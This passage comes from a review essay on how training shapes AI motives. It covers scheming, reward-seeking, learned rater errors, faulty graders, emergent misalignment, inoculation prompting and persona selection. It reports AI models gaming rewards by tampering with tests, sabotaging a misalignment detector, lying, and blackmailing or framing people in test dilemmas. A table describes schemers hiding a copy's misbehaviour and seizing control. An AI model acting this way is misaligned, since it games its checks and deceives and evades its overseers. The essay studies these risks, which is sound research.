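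Belrose and Pope also argued from inductive bias. Networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. This may count against schemers, but it isn't decisive, because language models can learn to change their behaviour in response to cues as small as the tags in the "Alice" and "Bob" experiment.

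### Why reward may not become the goal

The best argument for patchworks is about how reinforcement learning works. Alex Turner pointed out that reward is a signal that changes a network, and the network need not aim at it. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent that hard-codes the answers to tests does not necessarily qualify, since it might do that out of habit or because it takes passing the tests to be the task.

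Turner imagines a robot that a person trains to put away rubbish by pressing a reward button. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". The update strengthens thoughts about the button only if they helped to produce the action. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing it would change its motives and lead it to put away less rubbish. A robot that cares about putting away rubbish then has a reason not to press the button.

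Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek it, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a red object, training favours going to red objects just as strongly as seeking reward. Mathematical guarantees that a learner will find the policy with the most reward don't rule this out, because they hold only if the learner tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

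Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards of past actions. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. For example, the chess and Go program AlphaZero searches ahead for moves that its networks predict will win.

Christiano's reply goes further because it also applies to policy-gradient methods. Turner's argument works if reward always coincides with completing the task, which is a very strong condition. With human feedback, a model can often score slightly higher by predicting what the rater will like than by doing the task. In the coding example, "write correct code" scores 13 points and "get reward" scores 15. A model that has enough knowledge of the world to predict these differences will get more reward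 by choosing whatever it predicts will be rewarded, and gradient descent will tend to favour that way of choosing.

Byrnes suggested that the gap might not matter, either because the model would avoid situations where the task and the reward diverge, as people avoid addictive drugs, or because some other bias in training would outweigh a small difference in reward. A patchwork could also close the gap by adding a rule for each kind of error. Christiano's reply is therefore a clearer argument against the intended policy than against patchworks, which are at a disadvantage only if the errors are too varied for separate rules to cover.

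Turner has since withdrawn one of his reasons. He had assumed that an agent would develop other motives before it learned what reward was, as children care about friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the first update. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one unprompted.

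### What each family would do once training ends

In the January 2026 article, Mallen divided fitness-seekers more finely, because "reward" can mean several things. A reward-on-the-episode seeker aims at the reward for the whole episode. A return-on-the-action seeker aims at the quantity that strengthens each single action, which is the sum of later rewards with distant ones discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

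Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an agent can have 3 points now or 3.2 points one step later. An agent that seeks the largest total reward will wait for the 3.2 points, while one that seeks the largest return will take the 3 points now, because discounting reduces the later 3.2 points to 2.88. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, and then the two agents behave alike. A deployment influence-seeker tries to remain the deployed model, even if this means giving up reward.

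Developers could try to tell these motives apart with what Mallen calls an honest test. They would truthfully tell the model that it will get a high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated system, such as setting its own reward to the maximum. The table shows how idealised models would likely behave in this test and in two situations after training.

| Motive | In an honest test | When it monitors a copy of itself | When it could safely take control |
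|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Takes the reward | Reports misbehaviour if it expects a reward for reporting | May do so if this secures its reward |
| Influence in deployment | Declines, to avoid replacement | May stay silent, since a report could get both copies withdrawn | Likely does so, since nobody could then replace it |
| Scheming | Declines, to keep its influence | Stays silent if this serves its long-term goal | Does so if this serves its long-term goal |
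| Patchwork | Depends on which habits the test triggers | Depends on its habits | Usually has no such plan, though some mixtures could |

Honest tests work only if the model believes the offer. Training against these tests could teach the model to distrust developers without changing what it seeks. More generally, Mallen worries that repeatedly discarding models that fail visible tests favours influence-seekers and schemers, which pass because they avoid notice, though it may also produce an aligned model. Keeping the tests out of training reduces this danger but doesn't remove it if developers keep changing the training until the test results look good.

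It is unclear what a reward-seeker would do when no reward is coming. It might act as if it were still in training, since an agent that always does so never loses reward by wrongly assuming that training has ended. Or its other motives might guide its behavior more as it becomes more confident that training is over. In that case, a partly reward-seeking model with good secondary motives could behave better in real use than in training, and one with a slight interest in long-term power could behave worse.

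Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) argues that most fitness-seekers would be safer than schemers. Each copy of a reward-seeker seeks only its own reward, so it has little reason to help the other copies, and developers can satisfy it with few resources. The main near-term danger is work that only looks good. Safety research is hard to check, and a reward-seeker doing it would do well on whatever its graders can check and neglect the rest.

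A model's motives could also change after training. Copies of a model can share notes or a memory, so a copy that adopts an ambitious goal during a long task could pass it on to the others. The behavioral selection model leaves out this kind of change, as well as changes that come from an AI reflecting on its own aims. Mallen has since written that such reflection might be the main cause of AI motives.

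## Whether errors in human feedback are worth learning

The views in the last three sections depend partly on whether a network learns raters' mistakes or treats them as noise. If it treats them as noise, it can still end up close to the intended policy. If it learns them, training moves it towards predicting the raters or the recorded scores. Learning the mistakes lowers the loss, but it requires extra computation to predict when a rater will be wrong.

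### Yudkowsky's argument and Tyre's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in June 2022 that the best predictor of human ratings includes the raters' mistakes. Point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, describes these mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A rule that covers them predicts ratings better than a rule that describes only what people want, because it correctly predicts high ratings for cases that fool people. Yudkowsky concluded that a system that perfectly learned and maximised the rewards raters assign would kill the raters.

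In a 2023 dialogue with John Wentworth, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre didn't see why it would be fatal for a reward model to be slightly wrong in a predictable direction, though some value would be lost where it was wrong. Wentworth replied that an approximate reward model is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are far off in many situations. For example, waiting in line might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of a visitor's memory of it. A commenter added that most people, asked how much to spend to save one child from leukaemia, would say there is no limit. A system that followed that answer literally would spend everything on one child.

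Wentworth expected a capable network to have a fairly human concept of happiness but to pursue high ratings instead, because pursuing them earns more reward wherever the two differ in training. He also noted that point 20 describes what happens if a system optimises hard for ratings, but doesn't show that training on ratings produces such a system.

Tyre hoped that a network trained on examples in which stabbing, shooting and freezing people are bad would learn that violating anyone's body is bad. If it generalised less than that, it might treat a knife with a different handle as an exception, and if it generalised further, it might work out the process behind the ratings and pursue that. Tyre thought a network might learn simple rules such as "don't hurt the humans" early, before it could model raters in detail. Wentworth expected such rules to matter less in an AI that plans in general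 terms, though he thought this depended on how the AI became powerful.

Another hope is to improve the grader. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), one team member mostly agreed with point 20 but called it misleading, because developers hope to make the process that oversees a model smarter than the model, so that the model could not easily exploit the remaining errors.

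### Paying for a more accurate model

Tyre's middle range has a counterpart in the theory of compression, which Marty and colleagues use to predict what a network will learn. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels of N training examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a model p, then uses it to encode the labels. A label y to which the model gives probability p(y | x) takes −log₂ p(y | x) bits. A label with a probability of 98% therefore costs 0.03 bits, and one with a probability of 2% costs 5.6 bits. The total cost is

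L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model. Averaged over possible datasets of size N, this becomes

L(p) + N(H + D(p)).

Here H is the randomness in each label that no model can predict, and D(p) is the number of extra bits needed per label because the model's probabilities are wrong. Since H is the same for every model, the best model has the lowest L(p) + N·D(p).

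The sender pays for the model once but pays for its inaccuracy with every label. Suppose model c is more complex than model s and also more accurate. Their total costs are equal at

N* = (L(c) − L(s)) / (D(s) − D(c)).

The trade-off favors the simple model when there are fewer than N* examples and the complex model when there are more. The free-energy formula from singular learning theory describes a similar trade-off, but its penalty for complexity grows slowly with the amount of data.

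The most accurate model may not be the one that developers want. Take three models that sort photographs into water birds and land birds:

- The first looks at the background, because most of the water birds in the training photographs are on water.
- The second looks at the bird's feathers, beak and feet.
- The third also picks up clues about which collection a photograph comes from, and uses the quirks of each collection to predict its labels.

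The second model is the robust one, because it still works on photographs from a new collection. Suppose each model is more complex and more accurate than the one before. With little data, the background model has the shortest total description length. The robust model has the shortest when the amount of data is between N_min, the N* of the first two models, and N_max, the N* of the last two. If N_min is higher than N_max, the robust model never has the shortest.

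More data therefore helps at first, because it rules out the crude shortcut, but later hurts, because it makes the quirks worth learning. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of training data can protect a robust solution.

### Coloured digits

To test the two limits, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In the test of the lower limit, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour gave it 75% of the time. A model that uses only colour needs about 0.81 bits to encode each label. If a rule for shapes took, for example, 1,000 bits more to describe than a rule for colours, using shape would give a shorter total description after about 1,200 labels. The networks did rely on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more.

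For the upper limit, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, so a network that used only shape could match at most 85% of them. But the images also contained enough information to predict the flipped labels. Each image belonged to one of two equally common groups. In one, red digits were labelled "5 or higher" and green digits "below 5"; in the other, the colours were reversed. Colour alone was therefore useless for predicting the label. A network could identify the group from a column of 32 pixels at the right edge, but only by memorising 100 patterns, 50 for each group.

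Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the patterns as the data grew. This is close to what Yudkowsky described, because the networks went from a rule about the digits to one that also predicted the wrong labels. Here, however, the researchers had put the patterns into every image.

Marty and colleagues repeated the tests with different noise levels and numbers of patterns. The amount of data at which networks switched correlated closely with the amount the theory predicted (0.976). Making a feature less reliable led networks to abandon it sooner, and adding patterns delayed the switch to them. Real networks switched gradually, though, because they can use some of both features.

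This agreement is somewhat less surprising given how the researchers measured L(p). They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was useful, then added up how much worse the networks trained on less data predicted than the final one. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The theory therefore predicts which feature wins partly from how fast similar networks learn each feature alone. The measurement requires training many networks, so the study used small ones with two hidden layers of 256 units, starting from random parameters.

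### What the formula would imply for raters

Marty and colleagues did not apply their formula to human feedback. The following calculation is only an illustration, with made-up numbers.

Suppose people label summaries as acceptable or unacceptable, and 2% of their labels are wrong in a way that depends entirely on the report, for instance on whether it has a certain kind of appendix. One model predicts the correct label and treats the errors as random. It pays

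−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits per label.

A second model also contains a rule for when raters err, which takes 500 extra bits to describe. With this rule, the model predicts every label with certainty, so encoding the labels takes no further bits. Learning the errors therefore saves 0.14 bits per label and shortens the total description after 500/0.14, or about 3,500, labels. The table shows how this changes with other kinds of error.

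| Errors in the labels | Bits saved per label by learning them | Labels needed to recover 500 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable errors on 2% of labels | 0.14 | 3,500 |
| Predictable errors on 0.2% of labels | 0.021 | 24,000 |
| Raters err 20% of the time on a recognisable tenth of the summaries | 0.069 | 7,200 |
| Predictable errors on 2% of labels, then random flips of a quarter of all labels | 0.015 | 32,000 |
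| No errors, or purely random ones | 0 | Never |

Making predictable errors ten times rarer means the switch to a model that predicts them takes only about seven times as many labels, because a model that ignores the errors assigns each one a lower probability when they are rarer. Careful raters can therefore delay the switch, but with enough labels the errors are still worth learning.

In the third row, the correct label is still the most probable even where raters are less reliable, so the theorem on learnable mistakes does not apply. A network can encode a lot of information about raters' weaknesses without copying their mistakes.

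The fourth row is relevant to Wentworth's suggestion that noise might hide the faults of a proxy. Random flips make the pattern about nine times as hard to find, but it can still be found.

OpenAI's dataset of 64,832 summary comparisons is larger than any number in the table. But the 500 bits are a guess, and the number of labels required rises in proportion to them. If modelling the raters took 10,000 bits, even the first row would require about 71,000 labels. Nobody has measured how many bits modelling real raters takes, and the number depends on how much the network has already learned about people.

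Using more raters removes errors only if different people make different ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who share working conditions may share errors, so checking whether the raters agree won't reveal those errors. A small shared bias can also grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. If answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward than the others, optimising for the reward initially makes agreement more common. Raters who slightly prefer to hear their own views can create this difference in reward.

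### When the model can cause the errors

In the calculation, 2% of labels are wrong whatever the network does. In reinforcement learning, the network can also learn to produce the outputs that the grader gets wrong.

Random errors still do limited damage. Suppose a grader approves wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, regardless of anything else about the answer. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is

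J = 1 − a − b.

As long as a grader rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, its errors only weaken the signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic graders. In one, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so right answers were rewarded only 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%, so this tolerance depends on the model.

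Predictable errors can do much more harm than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using graders with known faults. Graders that wrongly rejected some right answers mostly just slowed learning. But when one grader rejected every answer in English, the smaller model learned to answer in Chinese, and the larger one added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

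Graders that approved wrong answers had worse effects. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when a grader approved every answer containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. In that case, the model wrote Python-like code and made up the output rather than simply inserting the word.

The initial error rate did not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues also tested a grader that accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50, it approved nearly every wrong answer the models gave. The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors, so that the grader accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it went worse.

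However, models never learned some predictable errors. A phrase that triggered approval had little effect if the model rarely used it at first and its answers with that phrase were usually worse than average. So even an error that is easy to describe won't be learned through reinforcement learning unless the model produces the trigger often enough for training to strengthen it. Even then, the harm varies. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, faulty software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20.

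Using a correct grader at every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required a correct grader at every second step. In most cases the models learned the fault along with the task, and kept using the trigger in combination with correct reasoning. As with the summariser that copied whole sentences, their use of the trigger could be a habit rather than a prediction of the grader's judgement.

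### Describing the grader to the model

When developers try to remove the errors they know about, they can push a model towards others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty to stop a 3-billion-parameter model from exploiting a preference for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, neither of which happened without the penalty.

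*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the errors in the feedback and tells the model about them. Each training example comes with a description of its grader. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better grader than any in training. This is meant to teach the model how its answers should depend on the grader, and to keep it from treating the faults in its training feedback as part of the task.

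In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on political texts written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt included a label naming the viewpoint. The test prompts used a label for unbiased treatment, which never appeared in training. In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The label gave the grader's suggestibility, which determined the reward for approving a wrong answer. Training used labels from 33% to 100%, and the test used 0%. Both experiments included a control with shuffled labels to check whether the extra text alone made a difference.

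| Result | Before this training | Trained without labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed treatment of politics | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Approval of wrong sums | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |

The labels helped in both cases, but the original model was still the most even-handed. Training on slanted texts made it less even-handed, and the labels reversed a little under half of that loss. The original model also refused to answer more often. Harris and colleagues treat the size of the improvement with caution because the results were graded by another model from the same family as the one that wrote the training texts.

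The runs behind the average for sums differed widely. Six of the nine runs with correct labels learned to use them, and the other three stayed about as sycophantic as before, which gives a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The task was also easier than it may sound. Approving a wrong sum earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the label, while rejecting it always earned 1. On average the two answers earned the same, so a model without labels had little incentive to change. A model with correct labels had already learned in training that rejecting wrong sums earns more when suggestibility is low, and it only had to extend that pattern in the test.

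During training, the researchers also chose which version of the model to keep by testing it with a label of 17%, below the training range. They could do this because they knew the right answer to every sum.

Harris and colleagues expect developers to find it easier to describe how they give feedback than to give perfect feedback. They acknowledge that descriptions can also be wrong, and that a model may not believe in a grader unlike any it has encountered. The method also depends on developers knowing where their feedback is weak. If neither the rater nor the developers notice the missed appendix, the description won't mention it.

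## How pretraining changes which policies are easy to learn

The last section's calculation had one large unknown, the number of bits needed to describe how raters judge. That number should be smaller for a pretrained language model, because its weights already contain a lot of information about people. A few words, such as "answer like a flatterer", can therefore pick out a complicated policy. For such a model, a policy is simple if it requires only a small change to what the model can already do.

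Pretraining makes several competing policies easier to learn, including honest advice and flattery, because the text contains many examples of both. Researchers have not measured which of these two is easier to learn, but experiments since 2025 show that fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour can make it adopt a whole character that the fine-tuning data did not require.

### Insecure code and bad advice

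In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the models misbehave broadly in the original tests. The second control is more informative because the model learned to produce the same insecure code but generalised differently.

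The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps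 because the model already represents it.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", became more active in the misaligned models. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed the misbehaviour. For a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour on their test. This quick reversal suggests that fine-tuning had changed the balance between characters the network already had rather than building a new one.

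*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) examines where persona features come from, using four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmful advice gave misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B gave 62%. In the other three models, randomly chosen features from the same candidate list almost never had such an effect. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

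Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misbehave, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. The difference may be that the pairs show an assistant giving the answers, or that a model chose the wording. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. The researchers trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site, and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment. The most upvoted answers also caused some, though less, so part of the effect may be damage that any fine-tuning does to earlier safety training.

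### Why the narrow solution loses

A model that writes insecure code and otherwise behaves well would fit Betley's data just as closely. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared such a narrow solution with the broad one on the same data. They measured efficiency, which is how small a change in the weights achieves a given fit, and stability, which is how well the solution withstands disturbances to the weights. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the broad solution was much easier to reach by these measures. Efficiency is related to an earlier measure of simplicity, the size of the weights, and stability is related to another, the local learning coefficient λ.

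A toy model with two adjustable weights shows how pretraining could produce this result. Let g strengthen bad behaviour everywhere and c strengthen it only in answers about code. Both start at zero, and the training data require

sg + c = 1,

where s is how strongly the pretrained network already responds to the general weight. Gradient descent in this linear model finds the solution with the smallest g² + c², which is g = s/(s² + 1) and c = 1/(s² + 1). The amount of bad behaviour outside code is then

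sg = s²/(s² + 1).

With s = 1, half of the bad behaviour spreads to other subjects, and with s = 3, 90% does. The purely narrow solution, c = 1, also fits the data perfectly, but at s = 3 its sum of squares is ten times as large. The spread comes from pretraining rather than the data, because after pretraining the general weight needs a smaller change than the narrow one to produce the same behaviour.

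If developers add good answers on other subjects, fitting the data also requires sg = 0, and the only solution left is c = 1. The model then gives bad answers only on the subject where it was trained to give them. Dubiński and colleagues observed something similar when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With 20% insecure code, the rate under the same instruction was 22.3%.

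The evidence that a broad solution is easy to learn is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule to see whether training could find a better-behaved solution with a similar loss, and found none. But they tested only one model and one dataset of risky financial advice, and changing the schedule doesn't change the training objective.

Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment much less often than the early reports suggested. They trained each of 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code twice, and only two models became misaligned both times. Those two were among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, and misalignment correlated with model size (r = 0.67). However, Vetter and colleagues' much smaller models became misaligned after training on the advice data, as measured by a different test, so there is no general size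 threshold.

Misalignment also appeared late. In the runs where it occurred, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without measurable misalignment. This order is surprising if the broad solution is the easy one to learn. The models might learn a narrow habit first and the character afterwards, or both might grow together, with the character becoming detectable later because it shows in only a small share of answers. Zhang and colleagues usually found that misalignment increased as the training loss fell, which fits the second explanation slightly better. In either case, stopping training early may prevent the problem, and in five of the seven misaligned runs it could have done so while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

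### The same outputs under a different prompt

The request for insecure teaching material inspired a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this on harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the prompt was removed, but often still in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

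Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned each narrow behaviour and showed it without the prompt. For insecure code, a prompt about subtle errors also worked, but a similar prompt that mentioned only writing code did not.

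Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so training has less to change. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the prompt and 90% with it, the prompt cuts the loss from 6.6 bits to 0.15 bits. How surprising an answer is depends on what the model has already learned. After the researchers taught a small Qwen model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the direct instruction. A name linked in the same way to writing in capital letters had a weaker effect.

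In 2025, Anthropic found a similar dependence on the prompt in its production reinforcement learning. The study looked at reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by altering a test so that broken code passes. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model later produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being caught. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when programming.

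Anthropic then told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. Dubiński and colleagues say this substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Strict prompts against hacking increased it, according to the headline of The Decoder's article.

A model can write the same cheating code and earn the same reward whether or not the prompt permits cheating. An obedient assistant would cheat when given permission, but cheating without permission fits a model that disregards what people want. Training strengthens the computations that led to the output, and different computations can lead to the same output. We can therefore tell from the reward what the model learned to do in that situation, but not which more general policy grew stronger.

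The same may be true of mistaken ratings. A summariser could leave out the finding about older patients because the user asked only for good news, or because raters who skip appendices reward the omission. In the second case, training might make the model worse at reporting appendices and also more deceptive in general. But most human feedback is correct, so the results on mixed data suggest that any wider misbehaviour would appear mainly in cases that resemble the raters' mistakes.

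Inoculation also tends to produce a policy that depends on context. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on an arithmetic task that they could also pass by tampering with the test. The models cheated nearly every time when the prompt included an instruction about the loophole, and almost never without it. The paper concludes that the cheating depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalised.

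But removing the prompt is a weak test, because similar wording can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to nearly zero in most runs when the prompt was then removed. Yet the inoculated models nearly always called themselves Hitler when that prompt returned. In some runs, they also often did so when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

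The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own outputs. When GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt triggered misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Anthropic also reports, from a concurrent study, that developers can't reliably tell in advance which prompt will work and that longer training sometimes weakened inoculation's effect.

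### Near copies of a test, and the reasons behind an answer

Good behaviour can also spread beyond its training data. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these, the model acted as an agent that could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal. The researchers compared several kinds of training data and measured the amount of each in tokens, which are short pieces of text.

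| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Near copies of the test in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies in which it also discusses its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data contained only conversations in which the user was the one facing the dilemma, yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on near copies of the test improved the test score without a matching improvement in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the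 later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model originally misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so when it had to act as an agent, it relied on what pretraining had taught it about AI systems in dramatic stories. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also changed this starting point by training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

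In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different set of values, and then fine-tuned both on the same data. The models generalised to different values. The fine-tuning data was consistent with both sets of values, so the earlier documents determined which set each model adopted.

It is less certain that reasons made the advice data work, because better reasons came together with better answers. In one step of the pipeline, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The researchers also made many attempts before arriving at their best datasets, so the results are better evidence of what careful work can achieve than of what alignment training usually does.

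Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies of a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did this. A model can evidently learn a description of a character without fully adopting that character.

### Selecting a character

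*The persona selection model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers one explanation for most of these results. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, so people who talk to an AI assistant are dealing with something like a character in a story the network is writing. In a shorter statement of the idea, *Persona selection model*, Anthropic writes that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that is not human-like.

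Selection of this kind resembles Bayesian updating. To illustrate how it might work for insecure code, suppose that careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to one, and that a careless programmer leaves a flaw in half of all tasks while a malicious one leaves a flaw in every task. Each flawed answer then doubles the odds that the programmer is malicious, so after ten in a row the programmer is about as likely to be malicious as careless. If the user asked for the flaws, a helpful programmer would supply them too, so they are no longer evidence of malice. This would explain the results of both the teaching control and inoculation prompting.

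A commenter on the post objected that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so the theory would also have seemed successful if the models had stayed benign. The arithmetic above has the same weakness, because a programmer who is careless every time would fit the data as well as a malicious one. The arithmetic also predicts near certainty after 6,000 examples, whereas GPT-4o misbehaved in a minority of answers. A defender of the account replied that the flaws in Betley's data look gratuitous, and cited another experiment in which a model trained to use outdated bird names began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. The objector agreed that this was harder to explain away, but wanted predictions made before the results were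 known.

The more serious objection is that long reinforcement learning may overwrite the character that pretraining supplied. Another commenter quoted *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In it, a model first learns to be helpful, harmless and honest, then trains intensively on long tasks. The word "honest" gradually comes to mean less, so it constrains the model less often. The model also begins to gather resources because this helps it to be a better assistant. That justification fades because working through it takes computation, and gathering resources becomes a goal in itself. Mallen expected a similar decay to turn schemers into ordinary fitness-seekers, but in this scenario it undermines a model that began honest. The resulting model might still descend from the Assistant but resemble no character in the pretraining text.

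The free-energy formula from singular learning theory gives some support to this objection. Pretraining can make a familiar character easy to adopt, but enough training should eventually favour an unfamiliar policy if it earns more reward than any familiar character could. The amount of training needed depends on how much more reward it earns, which nobody has measured for a large model.

There is still little direct evidence. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, and that alignment improved further. But they tested this on a smaller Claude model in environments designed to teach harmlessness, and they do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking where the environment encourages it. When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage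 of oversight, but not the broad villainy that training on bad advice had produced. That pattern looks more like behaviour shaped by the task than like a stock character from fiction, though we can't tell from it whether the model had begun to aim at the reward itself.

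## Experiments on questions the supervisor cannot check

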